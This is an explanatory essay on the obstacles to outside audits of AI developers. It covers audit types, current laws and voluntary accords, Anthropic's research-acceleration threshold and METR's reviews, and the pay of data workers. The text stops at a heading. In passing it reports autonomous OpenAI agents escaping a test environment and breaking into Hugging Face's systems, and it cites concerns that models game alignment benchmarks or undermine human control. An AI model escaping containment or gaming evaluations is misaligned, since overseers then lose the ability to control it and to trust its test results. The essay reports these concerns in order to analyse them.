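# Why outsiders find it hard to audit AI developers

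## What it means to audit an AI developer

An audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of whether an organisation's conduct, or its claims about itself, match stated criteria. The practice developed in finance. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the word to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and the modern form to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders no longer ran the companies they owned, and they wanted someone other than the managers to check the accounts. Workplaces, food producers and airlines also have safety audits, in which an inspector compares what a business does with its own policies and with the law.

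For some years, people have proposed auditing AI developers, the organisations that train AI models or substantially extend existing ones. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that outsiders cannot see how a company builds its AI, so they cannot check what the company says about it. The company also has some decent reasons not to publish everything, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing misuse of its systems. The paper therefore proposes giving an independent auditor privileged and secured access to the private material, and letting that auditor tell everyone else whether the company's claims are accurate.

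They defined an audit as a comparison of an organisation's "present or past behavior" with relevant principles, regulations or norms. An auditor could examine, for example, how a developer had tested for safety and ethical concerns, and where it got its data and labour. An audit in their sense therefore covers what a company did as well as what it made. They did not specify who should carry it out, and suggested that it could be a body with government-backed powers to punish, several agencies within a government, private experts, or a company's own auditors publishing their results. They also conceded that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have now agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

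### Who audits, and what else goes by the name

Auditors classify audits by their own relation to the auditee, the organisation being examined. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a first-party audit as one that a company carries out on its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines the company or hires someone to do it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. The draft *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), from the international standards organisation ISO, divides audits in nearly the same way and counts government agencies among the third parties.

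People disagree about which audits count as third-party. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) reserves the term for audits by people with no contractual relationship to the company, so any auditor the company hires is a second party. The paper describes a dispute over pymetrics, a firm that sells software for screening job candidates. Academics working as its contractors examined its code and tested the software on deliberately biased data, and the firm marketed the published result as a third-party audit. Other researchers objected in an open letter because the firm had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

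The complaint seems fair, but the strict definition would also make an accounting firm a second party when it audits a listed company, because the company pays it. It is more convenient to call an audit third-party when the auditor is independent of both the developer and its customers. A fee is then evidence about how independent the auditor is, but it doesn't automatically rule out a third-party audit.

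Audits are easy to confuse with evaluation and verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true. Suppose a developer says that it pays every rater (a person who judges the model's answers during training) at least 15 dollars an hour. Someone who checks the payroll against that figure is verifying the claim, while someone who surveys the raters and reports their median wage is evaluating the developer. An auditor may do both, but must also compare the evidence with a criterion and conclude whether the developer met it.

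Certification is a further step, in which a body issues a certificate based on an audit. The EU's AI Act has a similar process for some high-risk systems, in which an independent "notified body" examines the system's technical documentation and development procedures before it goes on the market (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

A second tradition, from social science, uses the word differently. There an audit study is a field experiment. In the best-known example that Mökander gives, researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and the ones with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. Much of what computer scientists call AI auditing descends from this: they send a model inputs and study what comes back. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, work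 in this vein. One of their test audits estimates a model's fairness gap, the distance between its average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f is the model, x is the description of a person, A marks the group, and E is an average. With enough queries, an auditor can estimate Δ quite well. But the formula includes nothing about the developer, so two companies with the same f get the same Δ, even if one licensed its training data and the other stole it.

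### When the model passes and the developer may not

A model could pass every safety test it is given even though its developer copied much of the training data unlawfully and underpaid its raters. Whether the developer would pass an audit depends on whether the audit covers the developer's conduct as well as the model's behavior.

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) separates three layers of audit: governance audits of the company, model audits of the trained model before release, and application audits of the products built on it. It recommends all three, with the results of each feeding into the others. Safety tests belong to the model audit, so when a model passes them, we still learn little about how the company operates, including what it copies and what it pays workers.

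Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its face data, for which it faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

Auditing the whole company does not automatically fix this. Brundage and colleagues (2026) insist that auditors examine organisations as well as models. They warn against "abstraction error", which means treating one part as if it were enough to judge the whole. But the risks they want audited are misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unlawful copying and low pay fall largely outside that list, so a developer could honestly pass such an audit despite having broken copyright and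 labour law.

This is not a defect in the proposal, which is open about its scope. But the claim that a developer "passed an audit" is incomplete without the criteria. If they include data law and fair pay, the developer in the example fails regardless of its test scores.

Better tests of the model would not help much either. The same ratings produce the same model whether the raters earned 3 dollars an hour or 30. Underpaid raters may rush, and this may affect the model's behaviour, but people rush for other reasons too. Copied text can also leave a statistical trace, but at most this shows that the text was in the training data, while the legal question is on what terms the developer obtained it.

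### How a model is made, and by whom

The table below outlines how developers build a model, to help show where the relevant conduct takes place. Its stages come, with small changes, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

| Stage | What happens | Whose acts matter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | The developer gathers text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then filters out harmful material and duplicates | The people who made the material, data workers, suppliers, the developer's staff |
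| Pre-training | Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model picks up general patterns from billions or trillions of examples | Engineers, and sometimes a company that provides the computing power |
| Fine-tuning and human feedback | Engineers train the model further on chosen examples; raters judge its outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Raters, the firms that employ them, the engineers who write their instructions |
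| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model attempts problems in mathematics or code, and training rewards correct answers | Engineers who choose the tasks and write the checks |
| Integration and release | The developer adds a chat interface, filters and tools, and opens the system to staff, customers or the public | Product and safety teams, managers who approve the release, companies that build on the model |
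| Monitoring and updates | The developer studies how people use the system and trains it again | Users, engineers |

In real projects, the stages in the table overlap, and developers typically alternate between post-training (the third and fourth rows) and testing until the model meets their specifications. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Some of the training material now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher belongs to another company, the student also depends on that company's data practices.

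In 2020, Brundage and colleagues called AI development a sociotechnical system, a term for systems in which the relations between the human and nonhuman parts matter more than either part alone. For a developer, this system consists of the people, data sources and training processes that interact to produce a model and its behaviour. It extends beyond the company. In the example above, responsibility for the two wrongs lies with whoever copied the data, perhaps a supplier, and whoever set the raters' pay, perhaps a contractor in another country.

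The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, though it acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, which is whether the system and the processes behind it can be independently examined. A developer could in principle publish almost nothing and still be auditable, provided it kept good records and gave the right person access to them.

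### What an outsider needs in order to find compliance

An auditor who finds that a developer complied is making a claim about the whole network from outside it. The auditor needs eight things to make that claim with confidence.

1. The criterion has to be definite enough for a developer to fail it. No evidence could contradict a promise to "source data responsibly". A developer can break a promise to pay each rater the local minimum wage, and payslips will show that it did. Raji and colleagues see the danger in audits of companies' environmental and social records, where the vagueness of the subject can reduce a certificate to "cheap talk".

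2. The auditor needs a way to attribute acts to the developer. If a contractor underpaid the raters, someone has to establish whether the developer dictated the price, knew about the wages, or had a duty to ask. Otherwise the auditor has found a wrong without finding whose it is.

3. The auditor has to know the provenance of the data: where it came from, how someone collected it, and on what terms. Two identical copies of a book can differ in law, one of them licensed and the other pirated, so reading the dataset is not enough.

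4. The auditor has to know what the developer did in training. Many rules concern use and not possession. A company may hold its customers' conversations quite lawfully, having promised never to train on them. Or it may have trained the model on the very safety tests that it later reports passing, in which case the scores are accurate and close to worthless.

5. The auditor needs a view of how people, data and training combine. Suppose one team collects medical questions from volunteers who agreed to academic research, and another team trains a commercial chatbot on the files. The consent forms are in order, and the training logs are accurate. The breach appears only when someone reads the two together.

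6. The auditor needs access to evidence, most of which sits in the company's files or in the memories of its staff. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation that followed when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

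7. The auditor needs some reason to think the evidence typical. Audits generally rest on samples, as ISO notes, because time and resources are finite. If one in twenty of a developer's many data contracts is unlawful, a random sample of 50 will miss every bad one about 8% of the time. If the developer picks the 50, the sample can miss them every time, and nothing in the 50 contracts will reveal the difference.

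8. The auditor has to be free to report. ISO expects auditors to disclose significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreement with the auditee. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact whatever was not already public, and a reader cannot tell a harmless deletion from a damaging one. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, drew criticism for putting its final audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount.

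Independence is not on the list because a third-party audit is independent by definition. If the auditor in fact depends on the developer, the last two conditions will probably suffer, because the auditor has reasons to accept whatever sample the developer offers and to soften the report.

Few audits will meet all eight conditions in full. Falling short limits a finding but doesn't always invalidate it, and the effect depends largely on whether the auditor found a breach or compliance. One proven purchase of pirated books establishes a breach, even if the auditor saw nothing else and the developer chose which records to show. A finding of compliance covers every dataset and payslip within the audit's scope, so each one the auditor hasn't examined weakens it.

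When the evidence is limited, an auditor can often claim less. If the 50 contracts an auditor examined were hand-picked, the auditor can still conclude that those contracts were lawful, but not that the developer's data was lawful. An auditor who cannot trace the data may still reach a sound conclusion about pay. Brundage and colleagues' 2026 proposal applies this idea by defining four levels of assurance, meaning justified confidence in an audit's conclusions, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

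Some gaps are harder to work around. Without a definite criterion, an auditor cannot reach a finding, however good their access. If the auditor cannot publish a finding, it may still be sound and may still reach the company's board or a regulator, but the public cannot rely on it because they never see it.

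## The norms a developer is measured against

An auditor can't determine whether a developer complied until someone has decided what it should comply with. AI developers are measured against laws, their own published promises, technical standards and ethical principles, and breaches of some of these are much easier to detect than breaches of others.

### Laws, promises, technical standards and principles

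A law binds a developer whether or not the developer agrees to it. Some laws deal specifically with AI, but copyright, privacy and employment law apply to AI companies too. To establish a breach, an auditor has to find an act or omission that the law forbids. Suppose the law gives a company 15 days to report a safety incident, and internal messages show that its engineers had understood the incident by 1 March. If the company reported it on 1 April, it broke the law.

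Most leading developers have also published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company will watch for and what it will do as its models approach them. An auditor finds a breach by comparing the framework with the company's conduct. For example, a company might promise to finish certain tests before any release, but its test logs show that testing continued for a week after the release date.

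Companies write these promises themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among recent changes to the company's framework. An auditor therefore has to know which version applied on the day in question. If a developer loosens a promise a week before it would have violated the old version, it has technically complied, but the auditor should still mention the timing.

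Technical standards come from bodies such as ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and state lawmakers now use it as a baseline, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the laws below. ISO's standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. An auditor might find a breach if a required procedure is missing or has never been used. Such a standard binds only developers that have adopted it, or whose customers or regulators insist on it.

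Ethical principles are the hardest to audit. If a developer has promised to respect the dignity of its data workers, nothing counts as a breach until someone translates "dignity" into things an auditor can observe. For raters who look at violent material, an auditor could ask whether the developer offered counselling, and whether a rater could refuse a task without losing pay. Because the auditor chooses these questions, sensible as they are, the auditor should publish them before starting work. Otherwise the developer can fairly complain that it learned the criteria only after the audit.

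A developer's own promise can also become legally binding. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework may also break the law.

### Rules, open standards and duties about process

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards (in a different sense from ISO's technical standards). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official often decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

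With an open standard, the auditor bears much of that expense. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. If a company left its model on a public server, any auditor would find its security inadequate. An auditor could also reasonably object if engineers had known of a serious vulnerability for months without recording why they left it open. But in most cases, two competent auditors could examine the same defences and disagree without either being mistaken.

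Regulators can make a standard easier to audit by making it more precise. The AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they meet the Act's duties, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms.

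Precise rules have weaknesses too. A company can meet a deadline with a report that contains almost no information, and numerical thresholds can go out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but a developer may later find a way to build an equally dangerous model with fewer.

Duties also differ in whether they concern process or results. A duty to assess risks before release concerns process, and a developer breaches it by releasing a model with no assessment. Copyright is largely about results, because a company can infringe however careful its procedures were. A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, or be careless and release a safe one by luck.

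Most laws written for AI safety require developers to follow certain processes. This makes sense when the feared result is a catastrophe, because evidence of failure would come too late. But a finding of compliance then means only that the developer took the required steps. If the law also requires those steps to be "appropriate", the auditor must again apply an open standard.

### What binds developers in December 2026

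The main AI-specific norms for developers of general-purpose models are as follows.

| Norm | Status | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy; for models with systemic risk, also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Not required |
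| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | For signatories whose models pose systemic risk, write and follow a safety framework and report on each model | Outside testing of models, with exceptions; no audit of the company |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | For large developers, publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Not required |
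| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Publish, follow and annually update a safety framework; publish reports before releasing models | Required every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary; six companies | Set up internal controls, a safety team and board review | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |

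Of these, only the Illinois law makes an outside audit a legal duty. It also has rules on access, and on keeping and publishing the results. The Transparency Coalition's account gives no date for the first audit. (New York City already requires audits of some hiring software, but that duty falls on employers and employment agencies.)

Two other states are preparing for audits but don't yet require them. In California, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, and the recommendation could lead to a bill in early 2027.

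SB 53 takes a different approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes it as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report says California still has to work out how detailed a company's framework must be. This matters a lot to auditors because a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones, unless the state insists on detail.

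The White House accord leaves even more to the companies. The Hindustan Times, in *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026), reported that it asks them to set up their own safety controls and submit these to internal and independent external reviews. The September text had no deadlines, but the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have now accepted some, which Stan lists. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

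Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by 1 January. The promise about the board committee is almost impossible to break, since a company that aimed to meet and didn't has arguably kept its word. The auditors may also start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, which is a little odd. The early start could be useful if they push for standards precise enough to check. But the companies decide what the standards say, so different companies could pass quite different audits.

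### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how hard it can be to apply even a numerical criterion. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has warned investors that, as it hands more of this research to Claude, it may lose sight of processes that people then struggle to understand or control.

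Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think it is close to that. The other depends on the pace at which models improve. If g is the current pace and b is a baseline pace, the acceleration is

a = g / b

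and the threshold requires a to be at least 2, so that one year brings the progress of two baseline years. This is not the same as making each researcher twice as productive. Researchers might write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The policy compares the current pace of progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.

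Much of this rule depends on judgment, although it looks precise. Nobody can directly measure how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI. People can also reasonably disagree about what is "plausible" or "substantial", and "observe or expect" doesn't specify how confident the company has to be.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as low. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this rating was less confident than the previous one because the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too near the top for the tests to show much.

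Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report and showed it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. At that pace, a year produces about 11 days less work than two years at the baseline pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

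METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold and, as Zinner recounts, that the public report had understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

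People disagreed less about the number than one might expect. Everyone's estimate was close to 2, and the question was how to treat the uncertainty. Anthropic may well have been above the threshold in July if a policy applies once a doubling is plausible, but most people who had seen the evidence thought it was below the threshold if the policy applies only once a doubling is more likely than not.

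Later evidence raised the estimates but did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that Anthropic largely redacted from the published text, estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

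The result also depends on which models a reader counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could suggest one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace, but argues that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. An outsider who can see only public models might therefore apply the criterion correctly and still get the wrong answer.

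Anthropic's position changed quickly. On 2 November, in papers for its planned sale of shares, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, in the documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

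Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of a doubling will learn of it late. Anthropic admitted in the same papers that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a criterion based on expectation is harder to audit. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't name particular future models or give a size or date for the speed-up. An auditor with access could check when staff made the forecast, what data they used and whether they had applied the same method in August, but could not yet check whether the forecast is right.

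It is also unclear how much the determination requires Anthropic to do. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work and to use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. An auditor could look for those records. The policy separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

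### Whether auditing is premature

Some people who favour outside scrutiny doubt that auditing is what AI safety needs now. In a September essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that auditing compliance with safety policies is a valuable aim for outside groups, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

She is concerned about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks simply because its training taught it to game them. Companies' claims about this risk are mostly too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. On this view, an auditor checking compliance now would have little worth checking.

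Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying material as they can. Competitors could then copy the precautions that work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which is difficult when they publish only a verdict.

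She seems right about the largest question, whether the risk of losing control is acceptably low. That is not yet a criterion that a developer can clearly pass or fail, so an auditor who certified an answer would be making a guess look authoritative. The Anthropic case suggests that careful people with good access can fail to answer even a much narrower question.

But much of what an auditor might check doesn't depend on that science. An auditor doesn't need to know how dangerous AI is to determine whether a company reported an incident on time or ran the tests it promised. Even the August dispute produced a finding that holds whichever side of the line Anthropic was on: the private report contained an important qualification that the public one lacked.

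For example, in an earlier review in May 2026, METR examined the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

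Reviews like this can also improve the criteria. METR complained in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could automate all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic had revised its threshold and was reporting leading indicators, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason. Singer and colleagues argue similarly for SB 53, saying that regulating AI too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed, so a law that generates evidence now can help lawmakers write better ones later.

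The two approaches can work together as long as nobody mistakes one for the other. Cotra's worry would come true if an auditor confirmed that a company filed its reports on time and the company then advertised that its models had passed a safety audit.

### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose a form of audit that suits this situation. An independent reviewer would assess whether the company is following its own safety framework. The reviewer would not have to decide how much risk society should accept.

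They expect such reviews to make companies more likely to keep their promises, and to give some assurance to boards and staff as well as to outsiders. They also see drawbacks, since a reviewer who handles sensitive material creates a security risk, the work takes money and staff time, and a bad result could damage the company's reputation. They think practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them. A company would have to settle who conducts the review and when, what information the reviewer can use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, and how the findings should affect decisions about developing and releasing models. For each question, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start small.

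A reviewer would probably begin by breaking the framework into separate commitments. To check a promise to test each model before release, the reviewer would compare test records with release dates. To check a promise to keep a model secure, the reviewer would need to agree with the company beforehand on what counts as secure, or rely on professional judgement and say so. A threshold like Anthropic's would need a date, a baseline and a required level of confidence before anyone could tell whether the company had crossed it.

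Some commitments will be worded too vaguely for a reviewer to tell whether the company kept them. The reviewer should report these separately from both compliance and breach. If the reviewer counted vague promises as kept, the company with the vaguest framework would get the best result.

Any weakness in the framework also weakens a compliance review. A company that promises little can pass easily, even if it behaves worse than one that promises a great deal and fails. Readers therefore need to see the framework alongside the result. In California, failing to follow the framework can be a legal violation, with penalties of up to a million dollars. That makes a review more useful to the public, but it may also make companies more reluctant to commission one.

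## The people whose acts make up the developer's conduct

Once an auditor has a definite criterion, they have to find out who did what, and which of those acts count as the developer's own. This is often difficult because many of the people who shape a model have never worked for the company that releases it.

### Who decides what

| Who | What they decide | What record usually remains | Who answers for it |
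|---|---|---|---|
| Board and senior managers | Budgets, deadlines, whether to release a model | Minutes, approvals, emails | The company, sometimes the directors personally |
| Researchers and engineers | Which data to use, what to reward, which tests to run | Code history, training logs, messages | The company, as their employer |
| Data-labelling vendors | Whom to hire, how much of the fee to keep, what work to pass on | Contracts and invoices | The vendor, and the developer if it controlled the terms or had a duty to check |
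| Subcontractors | Wages, shifts, targets | Local contracts and payrolls, often beyond the developer's reach | The subcontractor, and possibly the companies above it |
| Raters | Which of two answers is better | A click, a time and an account number | Mostly the companies that set the task and its terms |
| Domain experts | What a good legal or medical answer looks like | The training tasks they wrote | The expert for honest work, the developer for how it used the tasks |
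| Users | What to type, whether to allow reuse of their conversations | Conversation logs, settings, the terms in force that day | The developer |
| AI agents | How to carry out a coding task | Prompts, commands, code changes | Whoever assigned and approved the work, and the company |

Records generally get worse the further the work is done from the developer's offices. Verma and colleagues note that developers often treat documenting their data as optional, and that poor labelling is a particular problem in datasets from outside vendors. Many data workers have no written terms of employment, according to GIZ (2026), the German development agency.

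AI agents now write much of the code at leading laboratories. An agent can leave a fuller record than a person, because software can save every command the agent ran, but nobody can sue or fire an agent. If an agent removes a filter that kept private data out of a training set, the auditor needs to know who set the task, what permissions the agent had, and whether anyone read the change before approving it. An engineer who approves 200 changes a day probably hasn't read them all, so that engineer's approval is weak evidence of human control.

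Users decide very little. Someone who leaves a data-sharing setting switched on may never have seen it, and the developer designed the setting. The auditor should look at what the user saw at the time, not just today's privacy policy.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a government's decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

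An AI company's product can cause harm that nobody chose, even when everyone involved stayed within their instructions. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses. A researcher had written a guideline favouring confident answers because users liked them. A vendor's manager had given raters a four-minute target because the contract rewarded speed. A rater with no medical training had picked the more confident answer, as instructed. A product manager had released the model after it passed all the agreed tests, none of which covered doses.

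Thompson didn't think that this excused everyone, or that the person at the top should automatically take all the blame. He wanted to ask what each person had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. An auditor can similarly ask what each person could have changed, what they knew, and what they would have lost by refusing. On all three counts, the rater in the example is less to blame than the managers.

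An auditor can sometimes find a company at fault without finding any individual at fault. If a developer promised to check its medical answers but gave nobody the job, it broke the promise even if every employee behaved well. This helps less when work passes from one company to another, because each company may be able to show that it did everything its own contract required.

### One rating task, from guideline to click

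Suppose a developer promises that everyone who rates its model's answers earns at least $15 an hour, knows what the work involves before accepting it, and has suitable training. One of the developer's researchers writes a 40-page guideline for comparing answers to medical questions and estimates that each comparison takes four minutes. The developer pays a vendor $2.50 per comparison. The vendor keeps $1 and passes the work to a subcontractor abroad, which keeps 50 cents, cuts the guideline to two pages and offers raters the remaining $1. A worker reads two answers and chooses the left one.

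If the rater earns p dollars per task, spends t minutes on it and waits u unpaid minutes for the next one, the real hourly wage is

w = 60p / (t + u)

On paper, a rater earns one dollar per task, spends four minutes on each and never waits between tasks, which works out to 15 dollars an hour. If the task really takes six minutes and the rater waits one more for the next, the rater earns about 8.57 dollars an hour. The developer can still show the auditor a contract priced for 15 dollars an hour, and the subcontractor can show that it paid a dollar for every task.

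Many data workers wait for tasks without pay. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. The median worker earned 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits three unpaid hours a week earns about 13.60 dollars an hour, and someone who waits eight earns about 11.80. A union helped run the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it, so it may overstate how common unpaid waiting is. An auditor who looked only at hourly rates on payslips would miss this unpaid time.

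Rates elsewhere can be much lower. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Even at 25 cents, she would have to finish a task every minute to make 15 dollars an hour.

A worker's consent can also be less informed than the paperwork suggests. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), a worker in Kenya describes being told at hiring that the job was translating text. It turned out to include moderating content and training new workers, and it exposed the worker to potentially traumatic material. The contract, from the outsourcing company Teleperformance, gave the job title as a kind of Swahili customer representative and set the salary at 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month (roughly 230 dollars, or about 1.20 dollars an hour for a 45-hour week).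 This worker was moderating content, not rating chatbot answers, but some of the same outsourcing companies do both kinds of work.

The person who consented may not be the person who does the rating. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI for the labelling company Scale AI. Someone who works through a bought account submits ratings under another person's consent form and identity check.

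In the US survey, 87% of workers also said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a developer promised careful, trained raters, using hurried and untrained ones breaks that promise, whether or not the model is worse as a result.

### Raters who use language models

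Raters can also pass the work to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting people to studies, admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both figures concern written answers. People who only have to click on the better of two answers may use models less, or may be harder to catch.

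Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. They relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast completion. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

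The paper concludes that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from machine-assisted ones in this kind of work. Warnings and blocks on copying and pasting reduce machine assistance but don't end it. An auditor therefore can't confirm a claim that "humans rated every answer" by looking at the ratings. An auditor can more realistically check what precautions the developer took and what it did with suspicious answers. Of the researchers who had noticed machine-written text, 13.6% had kept some of it in their data without any special treatment.

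### When a developer answers for its suppliers

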